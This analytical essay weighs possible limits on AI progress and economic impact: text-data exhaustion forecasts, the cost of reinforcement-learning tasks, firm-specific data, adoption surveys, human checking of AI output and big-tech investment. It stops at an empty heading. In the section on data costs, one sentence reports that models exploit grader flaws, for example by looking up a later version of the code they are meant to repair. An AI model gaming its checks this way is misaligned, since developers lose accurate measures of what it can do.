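Investors can build more chip factories and power stations, but the text that trains language models is mostly a by-product of people writing for other purposes, so data looked like the best candidate for a true limit. People who say that AI will run out of data may mean that developers will run out of text to train general models, or that firms lack the records and worked examples to teach a model their particular jobs.

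### The date when the text runs out

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, compared the amount of text in existence with the growth of training sets. They expected developers to use up high-quality text in 2024, and low-quality text in 2032 or 2040, depending on how they projected demand. But after polling colleagues, they estimated only about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040. They thought developers would probably find ways to use data more efficiently once it became scarce.

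*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, rewritten 2024) bases its estimate of the stock of text on the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and four bytes make one token, the unit in which models read text (about 0.8 of an English word). After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the paper estimates a stock of 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40 per cent of it is good enough to train on, but training on the same text several times can be worth up to five times as much text. The two adjustments roughly cancel and leave about 400 trillion tokens.

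The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow fortyfold in 4.2 years, so developers would need the whole stock of data in 2028. The paper's median date is also 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

Demand for training data grows so fast that the size of the stock hardly affects when it runs out. Doubling the stock would postpone that date by less than ten months. Epoch AI's companion article, *Will we run out of data?*, explains why the projected date moved from 2024 to 2028. Carefully filtered web text had turned out to train better models than books and scientific papers, and models could learn from repeated passes over the same data. These findings raised the estimated stock about thirtyfold, from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, but postponed the date by less than four years.

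The date also depends on how much text developers use to train small models. They often use more than would be ideal, because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that developers would use up the text by 2027 if they did this moderately, and by 2025 if they did it to the extreme.

Even then, developers could keep improving their models for a while by making them larger and training them on the same text. Epoch AI estimates that this could support up to another hundredfold increase in computing before the gains level off. The computing used in the largest training runs has recently grown fourfold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take a little over three years. In its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI therefore expected electricity and chips to run short before data.

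### How developers got round it

The 2022 date has passed, and 2026 is the first year of the revised range. Outsiders can check whether developers have found substitutes for text, but not how much text remains, because the companies with the leading models don't publish the size of their training sets.

One substitute for human writing is synthetic data, or text that models write themselves. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence on the usefulness of synthetic data. Models that train repeatedly on their own output produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, although mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the result. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned geometry entirely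 from computer-generated problems.

The researchers count images and video as equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens, and at 2.4-fold growth, using all of them would delay exhaustion by less than two years. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They rightly thought this uneconomical, but a shortage that money can relieve shows only that more data would be expensive.

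The substitute laboratories now rely on most is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score best. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* notes that it worked best for language models on tasks with a clear check, such as code and mathematics. Barber and Denain, who gathered evidence from 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1 model, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. A typical task asks the model to repair a program until its tests pass. Others take place in an *environment*, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel site, where a grader checks whether the model built the right table or found the cheapest flat.

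Capability rose quickly during 2026, as the jump in FrontierMath scores shows. Suppose the probability of such a jump was 5 per cent if a shortage of text was holding models back and 40 per cent if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.125, which would lower the probability that text was the bottleneck from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent.

The same jump provides little evidence about whether good training tasks are scarce, because developers were buying many of them at the time. Better algorithms may also have helped developers get more from the data they had. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anson Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress has this effect, but it also cites researchers who think a lack of high-quality data could still hold models back.

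### What data costs

The Star's *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) reported that companies such as OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality text and sometimes paying for it. Google reportedly agreed that year to pay Reddit about $60 million annually for its users' posts. Such fees are a poor measure of scarcity because they also depend on how courts treat copying without a licence.

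Prices for expert-made tasks are more informative. The table draws on Barber and Denain's interviews, SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, and Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*.

| Item | Typical cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
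| Computing used to train on one task | about $2,400 | Mechanize |

Mechanize gets its figure by assuming that a model attempts a task 64 times, that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, and that the laboratory reuses the task five times. Under these assumptions, a laboratory spends 1.2 to 12 times as much on computing as on the task itself, so a bad task wastes more money on computing than it cost to buy. Mechanize sells training environments, so it benefits from this conclusion. One of its leaders, Tamay Besiroglu, worked on the forecasts that text data would run out and made the gold-rush comparison in The Star's headline.

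In 2024, Epoch AI proposed testing this claim by comparing what laboratories spend on data and on computing. Laboratories were spending far more on computing, and Epoch AI would expect the reverse if data became the bottleneck. Anthropic still spent much more on computing than on data in 2025. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, computing and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses that year. Data cannot have cost more than the remaining $5.3 billion, which also had to cover salaries and marketing.

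The gap between spending on data and spending on computing was still wide in 2026. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the environments would cost about 8 per cent as much as the computing over a year.

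Sales by data suppliers give a second estimate of spending on data. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to train and test models, has reached $3 billion in gross annualised revenue, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Three suppliers of that size would sell $9 billion a year. Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic alone costs about $31 billion a year, if OpenAI spends the $19 billion that Barber and Denain quote as a projection for 2026.

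Epoch AI's test is very strict, since an input can be scarce long before it costs more than everything else. The constant-elasticity formula implies that if data takes a tenth of spending, 1 per cent more data yields roughly 0.1 per cent more progress. That estimate holds only if laboratories can buy as much data as they want at the going price, and apparently they can't. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy but that managing them and checking their work is the main bottleneck. Models also learn to exploit flaws in the graders, for instance by looking up a later version of the program they are supposed to repair, so suppliers have to revise each task many times. A good task is therefore probably worth much more than its price.

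The pattern of gains fits a shortage of checkable tasks. Models improved fastest in mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. Naam's figures show much slower progress on messy work inside AI companies, where someone has to judge the result. Even within programming, a researcher at one of the newer, smaller AI laboratories pointed out that many solutions pass the tests but only some are well designed. However, mathematics and code also had more written material to begin with, and many AI researchers use them, so ease of checking may explain only part of the difference.

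Laboratories are spending money to get around the data shortage. Some build tasks in-house, and others work with software companies, as OpenAI does with Shopify and Stripe. Copies of websites are cheaper, but one researcher complained that many are too buggy to use. Website owners can also refuse access. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. More spending would probably fix buggy copies more easily than it would persuade owners to grant access.

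### Data that only the firm has

A model can learn from web text how accountants work in general, but that text contains little about how a particular company closes its books. Foody (2026) argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that an agent fails in practice unless it knows both how people do a task and how a specific company does it. Foody runs Mercor, which sells this knowledge.

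*Data-Driven Automation*, a paper by the economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, models how such knowledge could accumulate. Every task done by a person or a machine adds to the data about that task. More data makes machines more productive at the task, but with diminishing returns. In the paper's simulations, ten times as much data makes a machine about 1.6 times as productive. Firms hand a task to machines once that is cheaper than paying workers, and the machines' work then adds more data.

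The model predicts that automation starts fast and then slows sharply. In the simulations, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of time, so halving the share takes 15 times as long as the process has already run. People keep these last tasks because machines have too little data to do them cheaply. But this result assumes a fixed stock of chips and other capital. If investment can increase the stock, the model produces explosive growth and full automation by a finite date. The prediction of slow automation therefore depends on scarce capital as well as scarce data.

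In the model, a task can fall behind because it starts with little data or because each repetition provides little information, as with long jobs whose success is clear only at the end. A task also lags if data from other tasks doesn't help with it. In an example from Farboodi, Koh and Xia, core activities such as software benefit mostly from one another's data, and peripheral activities benefit little from the core's data. Machines take over the core while people still do most of the work in the periphery.

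They add that faster learning in the core can further delay automation of the periphery, because it draws capital to the core. Under their formula, this happens only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is above 1. At the low values that weak-link economists use, a more productive core makes it worthwhile to automate the periphery sooner.

Two assumptions make the model too optimistic about firms. It assumes that work creates data automatically, but in practice someone has to record it. The economists expect better workplace recording to solve this, and see today's hiring of experts as a way to get started. The model also lets every producer use all the data for free, but a hospital or law firm keeps its records to itself. Even with free sharing, no firm is paid for the data its work provides to others, so markets put too few machines on tasks that are short of data, unless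 tasks are very good substitutes.

There is little survey evidence on whether data is the limit. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that just over half of executives think people, processes and culture constrain AI more than the technology does. This finding does not isolate data, since a procedure nobody has written down is both a process problem and a data problem. Purchases are slightly more specific evidence. Mercor's customers more than doubled in a year, but only to just over 100, including the AI laboratories. Most firms either don't see missing task data as their main obstacle or haven't got far enough with AI to run into it.

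### Replacing "we will run out of data"

A better claim is that AI will improve more slowly at work that experts must judge than at work that a program can check, and that closing this gap will take a growing share of laboratories' budgets. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Claim | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|
| Cost: in 2028 a leading laboratory spends at least a quarter as much on data as on research computing | Data costs less than a quarter as much |
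| Delay: models do not match their end-2026 score on automatically checked software tasks on an expert-graded test of professional work until 2029 or later | They match it by the end of 2028 |
| Limit: scores on that expert-graded test stay flat from 2029 to 2031, although laboratories offer more for data | Scores rise, or laboratories stop trying to buy more |

The forecaster has to name both tests in advance and take them from a publisher that doesn't sell training data, which rules out Mercor's own benchmarks. The limit claim deserves a probability of about 3 per cent, because laboratories have several substitutes and plenty of money. The probability of the cost claim is closer to one in three, because data suppliers are growing fast but so is spending on computing. The delay claim has about even odds, since expert judgement is hard to turn into a grader but models have repeatedly improved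 faster than forecasters expected.

If missing records hold back automation, firms with long and complete digital records should automate more of a given task by the end of 2028 than firms of similar size in the same industry that lack such records. If both groups automate about equally, missing records were not the bottleneck.

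## Testing the claim that organisations adopt too slowly

A firm can have good records, enough chips and a grid connection and still not use AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the strongest version of the argument that slow adoption limits AI's economic effect in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and they expect this to take decades. In their account, researchers invent methods and companies turn them into products, but most of the economic gain comes when users reorganise their work around those products, and better models do little to speed that up.

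Several things slow adoption. Licensing laws reserve tasks such as prescribing drugs for qualified people. An accountant who signs a tax return is responsible for its errors even if an AI drafted it, so the accountant has to check it. Staff prefer the methods they know. Someone also has to connect the AI to the firm's billing system and archive before it can do much.

Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations are often right to adopt AI cautiously. The medical-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its own tests had shown good accuracy. In use, the tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that someone had already spotted. Mistakes like this tend to appear only in use, so hospitals have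 a reason to add AI in small steps. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Optimists reply that competition overcomes such obstacles, because firms that use AI to cut costs take customers from those that don't, and new firms have no old habits to break. Some evidence supports this. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found more AI use at younger firms, and Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites research showing a jump in new AI-related businesses in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. But by Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms and employ 56 per cent of workers, so start-ups could multiply for years before most people worked in one.

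AI can also do part of the adoption work. Connecting a model to a billing system mostly means writing software, which models do well, and they can convert old records or draft the paperwork for a regulator. They cannot accept legal liability or change a licensing law. If optimists are right about this, integration should get cheaper first, and the remaining obstacles will be those that can't be removed without someone's permission. Higher prices did little to relieve obstacles of that kind for nuclear reactors.

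### Adoption rates from 18 to 90 per cent

Whether adoption looks slow depends partly on how it is measured. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey divides its sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and surveys each group every twelve weeks. About 20,000 firms replied in each round in late 2025. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used this survey to estimate that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 per cent.

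Both figures are right. In a group of ten firms, nine might have 5 employees each and one might have 255. If only the large firm uses AI, 10 per cent of firms use it, but 85 per cent of workers have an employer that does. Neither figure measures the share of workers who use AI themselves.

Measuring how many people use AI at work requires asking workers. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 per cent of the workforce used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) gives a higher figure of 53 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, but it includes people who use AI only a few times a year.

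Surveys of executives give the highest figures. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty put employment-weighted use at 78 per cent in the same month that workers' responses gave 41 per cent. Allen attributes much of the gap between the Atlanta and Census figures to the samples, since large firms make up 27 per cent of the Atlanta sample and 2 per cent of the Census one. He adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use, which would raise the Atlanta figure. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, which *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares with other sources, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function. More than a third of them work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

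Payment records don't depend on what people are willing to admit. Ramp, which sells corporate cards, counts the customers who paid for an AI product in a given month. The count covers only firms that use Ramp, so the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates the result when it describes it as more than half of all businesses. The count also misses free tools and AI built into other software.

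Mreža's *20 % poduzeća u EU koristi AI tehnologije* reports a survey in which 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses, who are probably keener on AI than most owners.

| Source | Latest figure | Date | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
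| Census Bureau, by firm | 24.2% | Late October 2026 | Any use in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Census Bureau, by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, with each firm weighted by its staff |
| European Union | 20% | 2025 | Use by firms with ten or more employees |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 41% | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs |
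| Gallup | 53% | Third quarter of 2026 | Employees who use AI at least a few times a year |
| Ramp | 55.9% | September 2026 | Ramp customers that paid for AI that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Published February 2026 | Firms in four countries, according to their executives |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% | November 2025 | American executives' answers, weighted by employment |
| The Tribune | 86% | August 2026 | Graduates of the Goldman Sachs programme |
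| McKinsey | nearly 90% | May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function, by respondent |

A sceptic can quote the first row and an optimist the last, and both will be describing the same year.

### Two changes of wording

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". From 17 November it asked about use in "any of its business functions". The share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Almost all of the rise came from the change in wording. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation that some owners had answered no because they did not think of themselves as producing anything, and that some who answered no were using AI for hiring or accounting.

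The new Census question may still miss a lot of AI use. The European survey asks about eight technologies by name, and only 21 per cent of European firms that use AI use it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that ratio to the early 2025 American figure for production use, 7 per cent, and estimated that 34 per cent of firms used AI in some way, twice what the new question found. The estimate is sensitive to its input, though. Using the October 2025 figure of 10 per cent raises it to 45 per cent.

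The survey's wording changed again in 2026. In Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Census Bureau says it updated the wording because of the order, starting with the round that opened on 19 October, according to the survey page quoted in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the old name was AI and a new list of examples, such as data analysis and customer-service agents. The order defines the new term as the same technologies, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, so the bureau is still trying to count the same thing.

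The answers shifted immediately. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* compares the survey rounds before and after the change.

| Answer | 5–18 October 2026 | 19 October–1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

With about 20,000 replies a round, chance would rarely move the "do not know" share by more than a point, and that share had been near 10 per cent a year earlier. The new name is by far the most likely cause of the jump, although nobody has tested this. Use rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent among firms that gave a definite answer, but fell as a share of all replies.

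### How to read an adoption curve

Joining two series across a change of wording gives a misleading growth rate. Under the original question, use rose from about 5.7 to 9.6 per cent in the year to September 2025. Extending that series to October 2026 with figures from the new question makes use appear to more than quadruple in two years, from 5.7 to 24.6 per cent. Within each wording it grew 1.7-fold and then 1.4-fold, or about 2.4-fold in all. A single factor cannot correct the old figures, because Allen found that the new question raised the reading by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing. Only the eleven months to 18 October 2026 have both constant "any function" wording and the name AI.

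One way to test this claim is to compare firms' plans to use AI with their later use. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. If firms keep hitting obstacles they had not foreseen, use should fall short of their plans, and at first it did. TechInformed (2026) summarises a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in which firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months. It grew by 14 per cent. By late 2025 use no longer fell short, as just over 20 per cent of firms had expected to use AI and just over 21 per cent did. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the planned share between December 2025 and May 2026 never exceeded 23 per cent, yet use passed 24 per cent by October. Unexpected obstacles are therefore not what is slowing firms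 down now. Obstacles that firms know about could be, but this comparison would not reveal them because firms already allow for them in their plans.

How deeply firms use AI should be measured separately from whether they use it at all. Among firms that use AI, 57 per cent use it in three or fewer of the 15 functions the Census Bureau lists, most often sales and marketing. Of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs programme, 18 per cent have fully integrated it into their core operations. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI for 1.5 hours a week on average. If AI let them do three hours' work in that time, someone with a 40-hour week would get less than 4 per cent more done.

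Electric motors supplied 5 per cent of factory power in 1899. That figure measures depth of adoption, so the comparable figure for AI is Todd's 5.7 per cent of work tasks, not the quarter of firms that have recently tried AI. Depth is also growing. Allen cites a Gallup survey from mid-2025 in which 8 per cent of workers used AI daily, and Gallup's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is 16 per cent.

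Even deep use of AI does not by itself show automation, because much of it may be helping people with tasks they still do. Bonney and colleagues report that 66 per cent of firms using AI rely on it only to assist with tasks, and that AI led to job cuts at 2 per cent of firms. Firms that had put AI into more functions, and had spent more on changing their operations, were more likely to have cut jobs. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no such link to job cuts. A forecaster who wants early signs of automation should therefore watch the number of functions per firm, which the Census Bureau has so far asked about only in a special supplement.

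Finally, fitting a ceiling to the early part of an S-curve is risky. Adoption typically starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and a pause on the way up can look like the top. In November 2025 Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that employment-weighted AI use had slipped by a point to 11 per cent, with a sharp fall at the largest firms, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". The figures came from the narrow question that the bureau was about to drop. On the wider question, use at firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to almost 41 per cent in October.

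Even accurate data cannot show this early where adoption will level off. Suppose use was 17 per cent in December 2025 and 25 per cent in October 2026. An S-curve that levels off at 40 per cent and one that levels off at 90 per cent can both pass exactly through those two points.

| Ceiling | May 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.0% | 33% | 37% |
| 90% | 20.7% | 37% | 51% |

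In May 2026 the curves are 0.3 points apart, within the survey's sampling error. Two years later they will be 14 points apart. Until then, a forecaster's claim of a plateau rests mostly on an assumption.

### Health care against all firms

If licensing and liability determine how fast organisations adopt AI, its use should level off in health care while it keeps rising elsewhere. Over the eleven months in which the Census survey's wording stayed constant, the share of health care firms using AI rose from about 18 to about 28 per cent, while the share of all firms rose from about 17 to about 25 per cent. If health care supplies a tenth of the replies, its ten-point rise is uncertain by two or three points either way, so AI use in health care may not have grown faster than average, but it certainly did not level off.

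Suppose health care has a 15 per cent chance of keeping up with other firms if licensing and liability hold down its overall use of AI, and a 50 per cent chance if they do not. If health care does keep up, the likelihood ratio is 0.3, which lowers a forecaster's probability for the friction claim from 50 to 23 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that would make this result support the claim.

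Narayanan and Kapoor's version, however, is about decisions that can hurt someone, while the Census survey would count a clinic that uses a chatbot to draft appointment reminders. PYMNTS's *60% of Healthcare Firms Use AI for Chatbots* (2026) looks at the depth of adoption and finds that health-care companies had reached high adoption in 10 of the 75 tasks studied, compared with 27 in finance and insurance. Their most common uses were customer-service chatbots, at 60 per cent, and workforce planning, at 55 per cent, neither of which requires a medical licence. This is what one would expect if liability kept AI out of patient care. But the survey covered only 60 executives in three industries, and every percentage it gives for health care is a multiple of five, which suggests about 20 respondents. Those respondents also named old computer systems and poor data as their two biggest obstacles.

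Other industries fit the friction claim badly. Banks and insurers are among the most heavily regulated firms in the country, yet 34 per cent of firms in finance and insurance used AI in May 2026, against about 14 per cent in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the Census supplement, ranks information, professional services, education and finance highest for AI use, and agriculture, transport and construction near the bottom. The amount of desk work in an industry seems to predict adoption better than the amount of regulation. Health care has plenty of both, so its AI use might have grown even faster under lighter rules, and comparing it with all firms would not show that.

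Ramp's data rank health care below retail, the reverse of the Census order. This may be partly because clinics get AI inside their medical-records software, where Ramp's payment data don't capture it. A forecaster would reach a more pessimistic conclusion by running the sector test on payments than on the Census survey, which is a reason to name the source before running the test.

European data are better evidence that organisations matter. In 2025, 42 per cent of Danish firms used AI and 5 per cent of Romanian firms did, although much the same models were on sale in both countries and the same EU law applied. Some of the gap must come from differences in the two countries' industries and incomes. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute much of American workers' lead over European workers in AI use to differences in the workforce and in how firms are managed. Denmark's share rose by 14.5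 percentage points in one year, so well-prepared organisations can adopt AI quickly.

Testing the friction claim properly would require asking the same clinics about two kinds of AI use. If licensing and liability slow adoption, AI for billing and letters should spread through health care at about the national rate until the end of 2028, while AI that reads scans or suggests treatment stays far behind. If both spread at the same pace, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about health care, the field that best suits their argument.

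### What firms report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

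A gain of 1.4 per cent over three years is a little under 0.5 points a year. That is about seven times Acemoglu's figure for the whole economy and a third of Goldman Sachs's, though both are ten-year averages and neither comes from asking managers. Managers may be repeating what they have read about AI.

The lack of past effects is weak evidence for either side. Executives use AI for an hour and a half a week, so almost any theory would predict no visible gain, and the likelihood ratio is near 1. The forecasts are more useful because they can be checked at a known time. If executives look back in early 2029 and report a gain of under half a per cent, the friction claim will have passed a real test. A reported gain of 3 per cent or more would count heavily against it.

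In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before. Slow reorganisation would explain this, but so would competition. If every accountancy firm needs half as many hours for a tax return, competition lowers fees and clients keep the gain, so the firms' profits stay the same even though output per hour has doubled. The share of firms reporting a profit effect is therefore a poor measure of adoption, and output per hour or the price of the service would be a better test of the claim.

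Small firms are more positive about AI. In the Goldman Sachs programme, 93 per cent of AI users said it had helped their business and 74 per cent named efficiency or saved time as a major benefit. Yet 84 per cent had not changed the size of their workforce, while 6 per cent had cut jobs and 5 per cent had added some. Saved time will not appear in productivity figures unless firms use it to increase sales or reduce hours.

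The reasons firms give for adopting AI do not help much with forecasting. Researchers at the Bureau of Economic Analysis compared industries' reported use of AI in 2016–2018 with their later growth. Industries that had wanted to expand their range of products later had faster productivity growth. Those that had wanted to automate work showed no statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to growth. This is weak evidence about the 2020s, because the technology of those years had little in common with present models.

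Gallup's figure for daily use of AI at work has recently been rising by about six percentage points a year. At that rate it would go from 16 per cent to about 35 per cent by the third quarter of 2029. A fair version of the claim is that the figure will still be below 30 per cent then, and that most of the employers who lag will blame rules, integration or staff rather than say they have no use for AI. This has perhaps a one in four chance of being true. The chance that daily use stops rising for good below 30 per cent is nearer one in twenty. Reorganising will almost certainly cost firms a good deal of money, but nobody publishes regular figures on that cost.

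### Checking as the scarce input

When AI produces work quickly, somebody still has to check whether it is any good. Say an accountant spends 70 minutes drafting a report and 30 checking it. If AI drafts it instantly, she can finish 3.3 times as many reports in the same time. But because she did not write the draft, she may need an hour to check it, and then she can finish only 1.7 times as many. Doubling the checking time halves her output, however good the drafting becomes.

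The clearest sign of this so far comes from science. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing.

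If a laboratory can test five hypotheses a month and its staff think of six, its backlog grows by one a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the backlog grows by seven a month, but the laboratory still tests five. It gains only if the five it picks are better than before, though that gain may be large. A growing backlog is not harmful in itself, and it doesn't measure how much scientists would pay for more testing. If testing is the bottleneck, we should expect laboratories to start moving money from analysts to technicians and instruments.

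Moderators at arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journals review them, have met the same problem. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more thin papers. From 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Authors do not pay for moderation, so the shortage led to rationing instead of a higher price, much as it does in the queue for grid connections. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. Few authors post more than two papers a month, and co-authors can take turns submitting, so the cap probably affects few people.

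People have to check the work wherever no program can judge the result. Models also learn these kinds of work most slowly, so the lack of automatic checks holds AI back in both ways.

Firms that lack the capacity to check AI output can use it unchecked. Among the small businesses that use AI in the Goldman Sachs programme, the share using it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18 to 42 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while the share using it to write marketing copy fell from 74 to 65 per cent. These firms are moving towards work in which mistakes cost more. Either they find the output easy to verify or they trust it, and 74 per cent of them have no formal policy on how staff may use AI. If costly errors became more common, such firms would eventually return to checking, and their insurers would probably notice the increase first.

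A forecaster who believes that checking will hold research back could predict that, in a repeat of the scientists' survey in late 2028, the share whose backlog has grown will still be at least ten percentage points above the share whose backlog has shrunk. The gap is now about 16 points. Ideas will keep getting easier to produce, but simulations and some automated experiments will also get easier to run. The prediction has perhaps a 60 per cent chance of coming true.

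## What investment does and does not show

A technology company that fills a data centre with chips is betting that the bottlenecks downstream will ease. The chips pay for themselves only if customers soon find work for them and can check and use the results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, assumes that its servers last six years and its data centres seven to forty. A server bought in 2026 must therefore earn back its cost by about 2032, which will be hard if customers need decades to reorganise their work.

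A company that invests in AI is betting on its own sales, which can grow without much effect on GDP. If shops move their advertising from newspapers to Meta, Meta's investment pays off and the economy barely changes. High spending also doesn't show that upstream bottlenecks are easing, since a shortage of memory chips makes every data centre more expensive.

### What the companies spend

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, adds up the capital expenditure of the five American companies that build most AI infrastructure. The total was $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. For 2026, the paper uses forecasts that mostly came from the companies themselves. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' newer guidance from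 October.

| $ billion | 2025 | 2026, Wachter and Wachter | 2026, October guidance | 2027, Wachter and Wachter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 21 | 65 | not in his list | 105 |
| Total | 381 | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle | 1,090 |

The 2026 total is about 2.4 per cent of American GDP. Investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 per cent.

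Spending appears to double between 2025 and 2026 partly because of how Microsoft's spending is counted. The $65 billion figure for Microsoft covers the year to June 2025 and leaves out much of its leased equipment. According to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI capex is booming*, Microsoft's finance chief said in the spring that spending of $190 billion in 2026 would be 61 per cent more than in 2025, which implies about $118 billion for 2025. Using that figure, the four largest companies spent about $413 billion in 2025, and their October guidance for 2026 is about 78 per cent higher. The $413 billion total is close to the $410 billion in a Wall Street Journal count reported in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*.

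Some of the increase buys no extra capacity. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of the $190 billion, or 13 per cent, to more expensive components.

None of the companies has given a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest will probably spend $1 trillion, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the big cloud companies. The companies will probably replace these estimates with guidance in their January and February earnings reports.

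### Other reasons to spend

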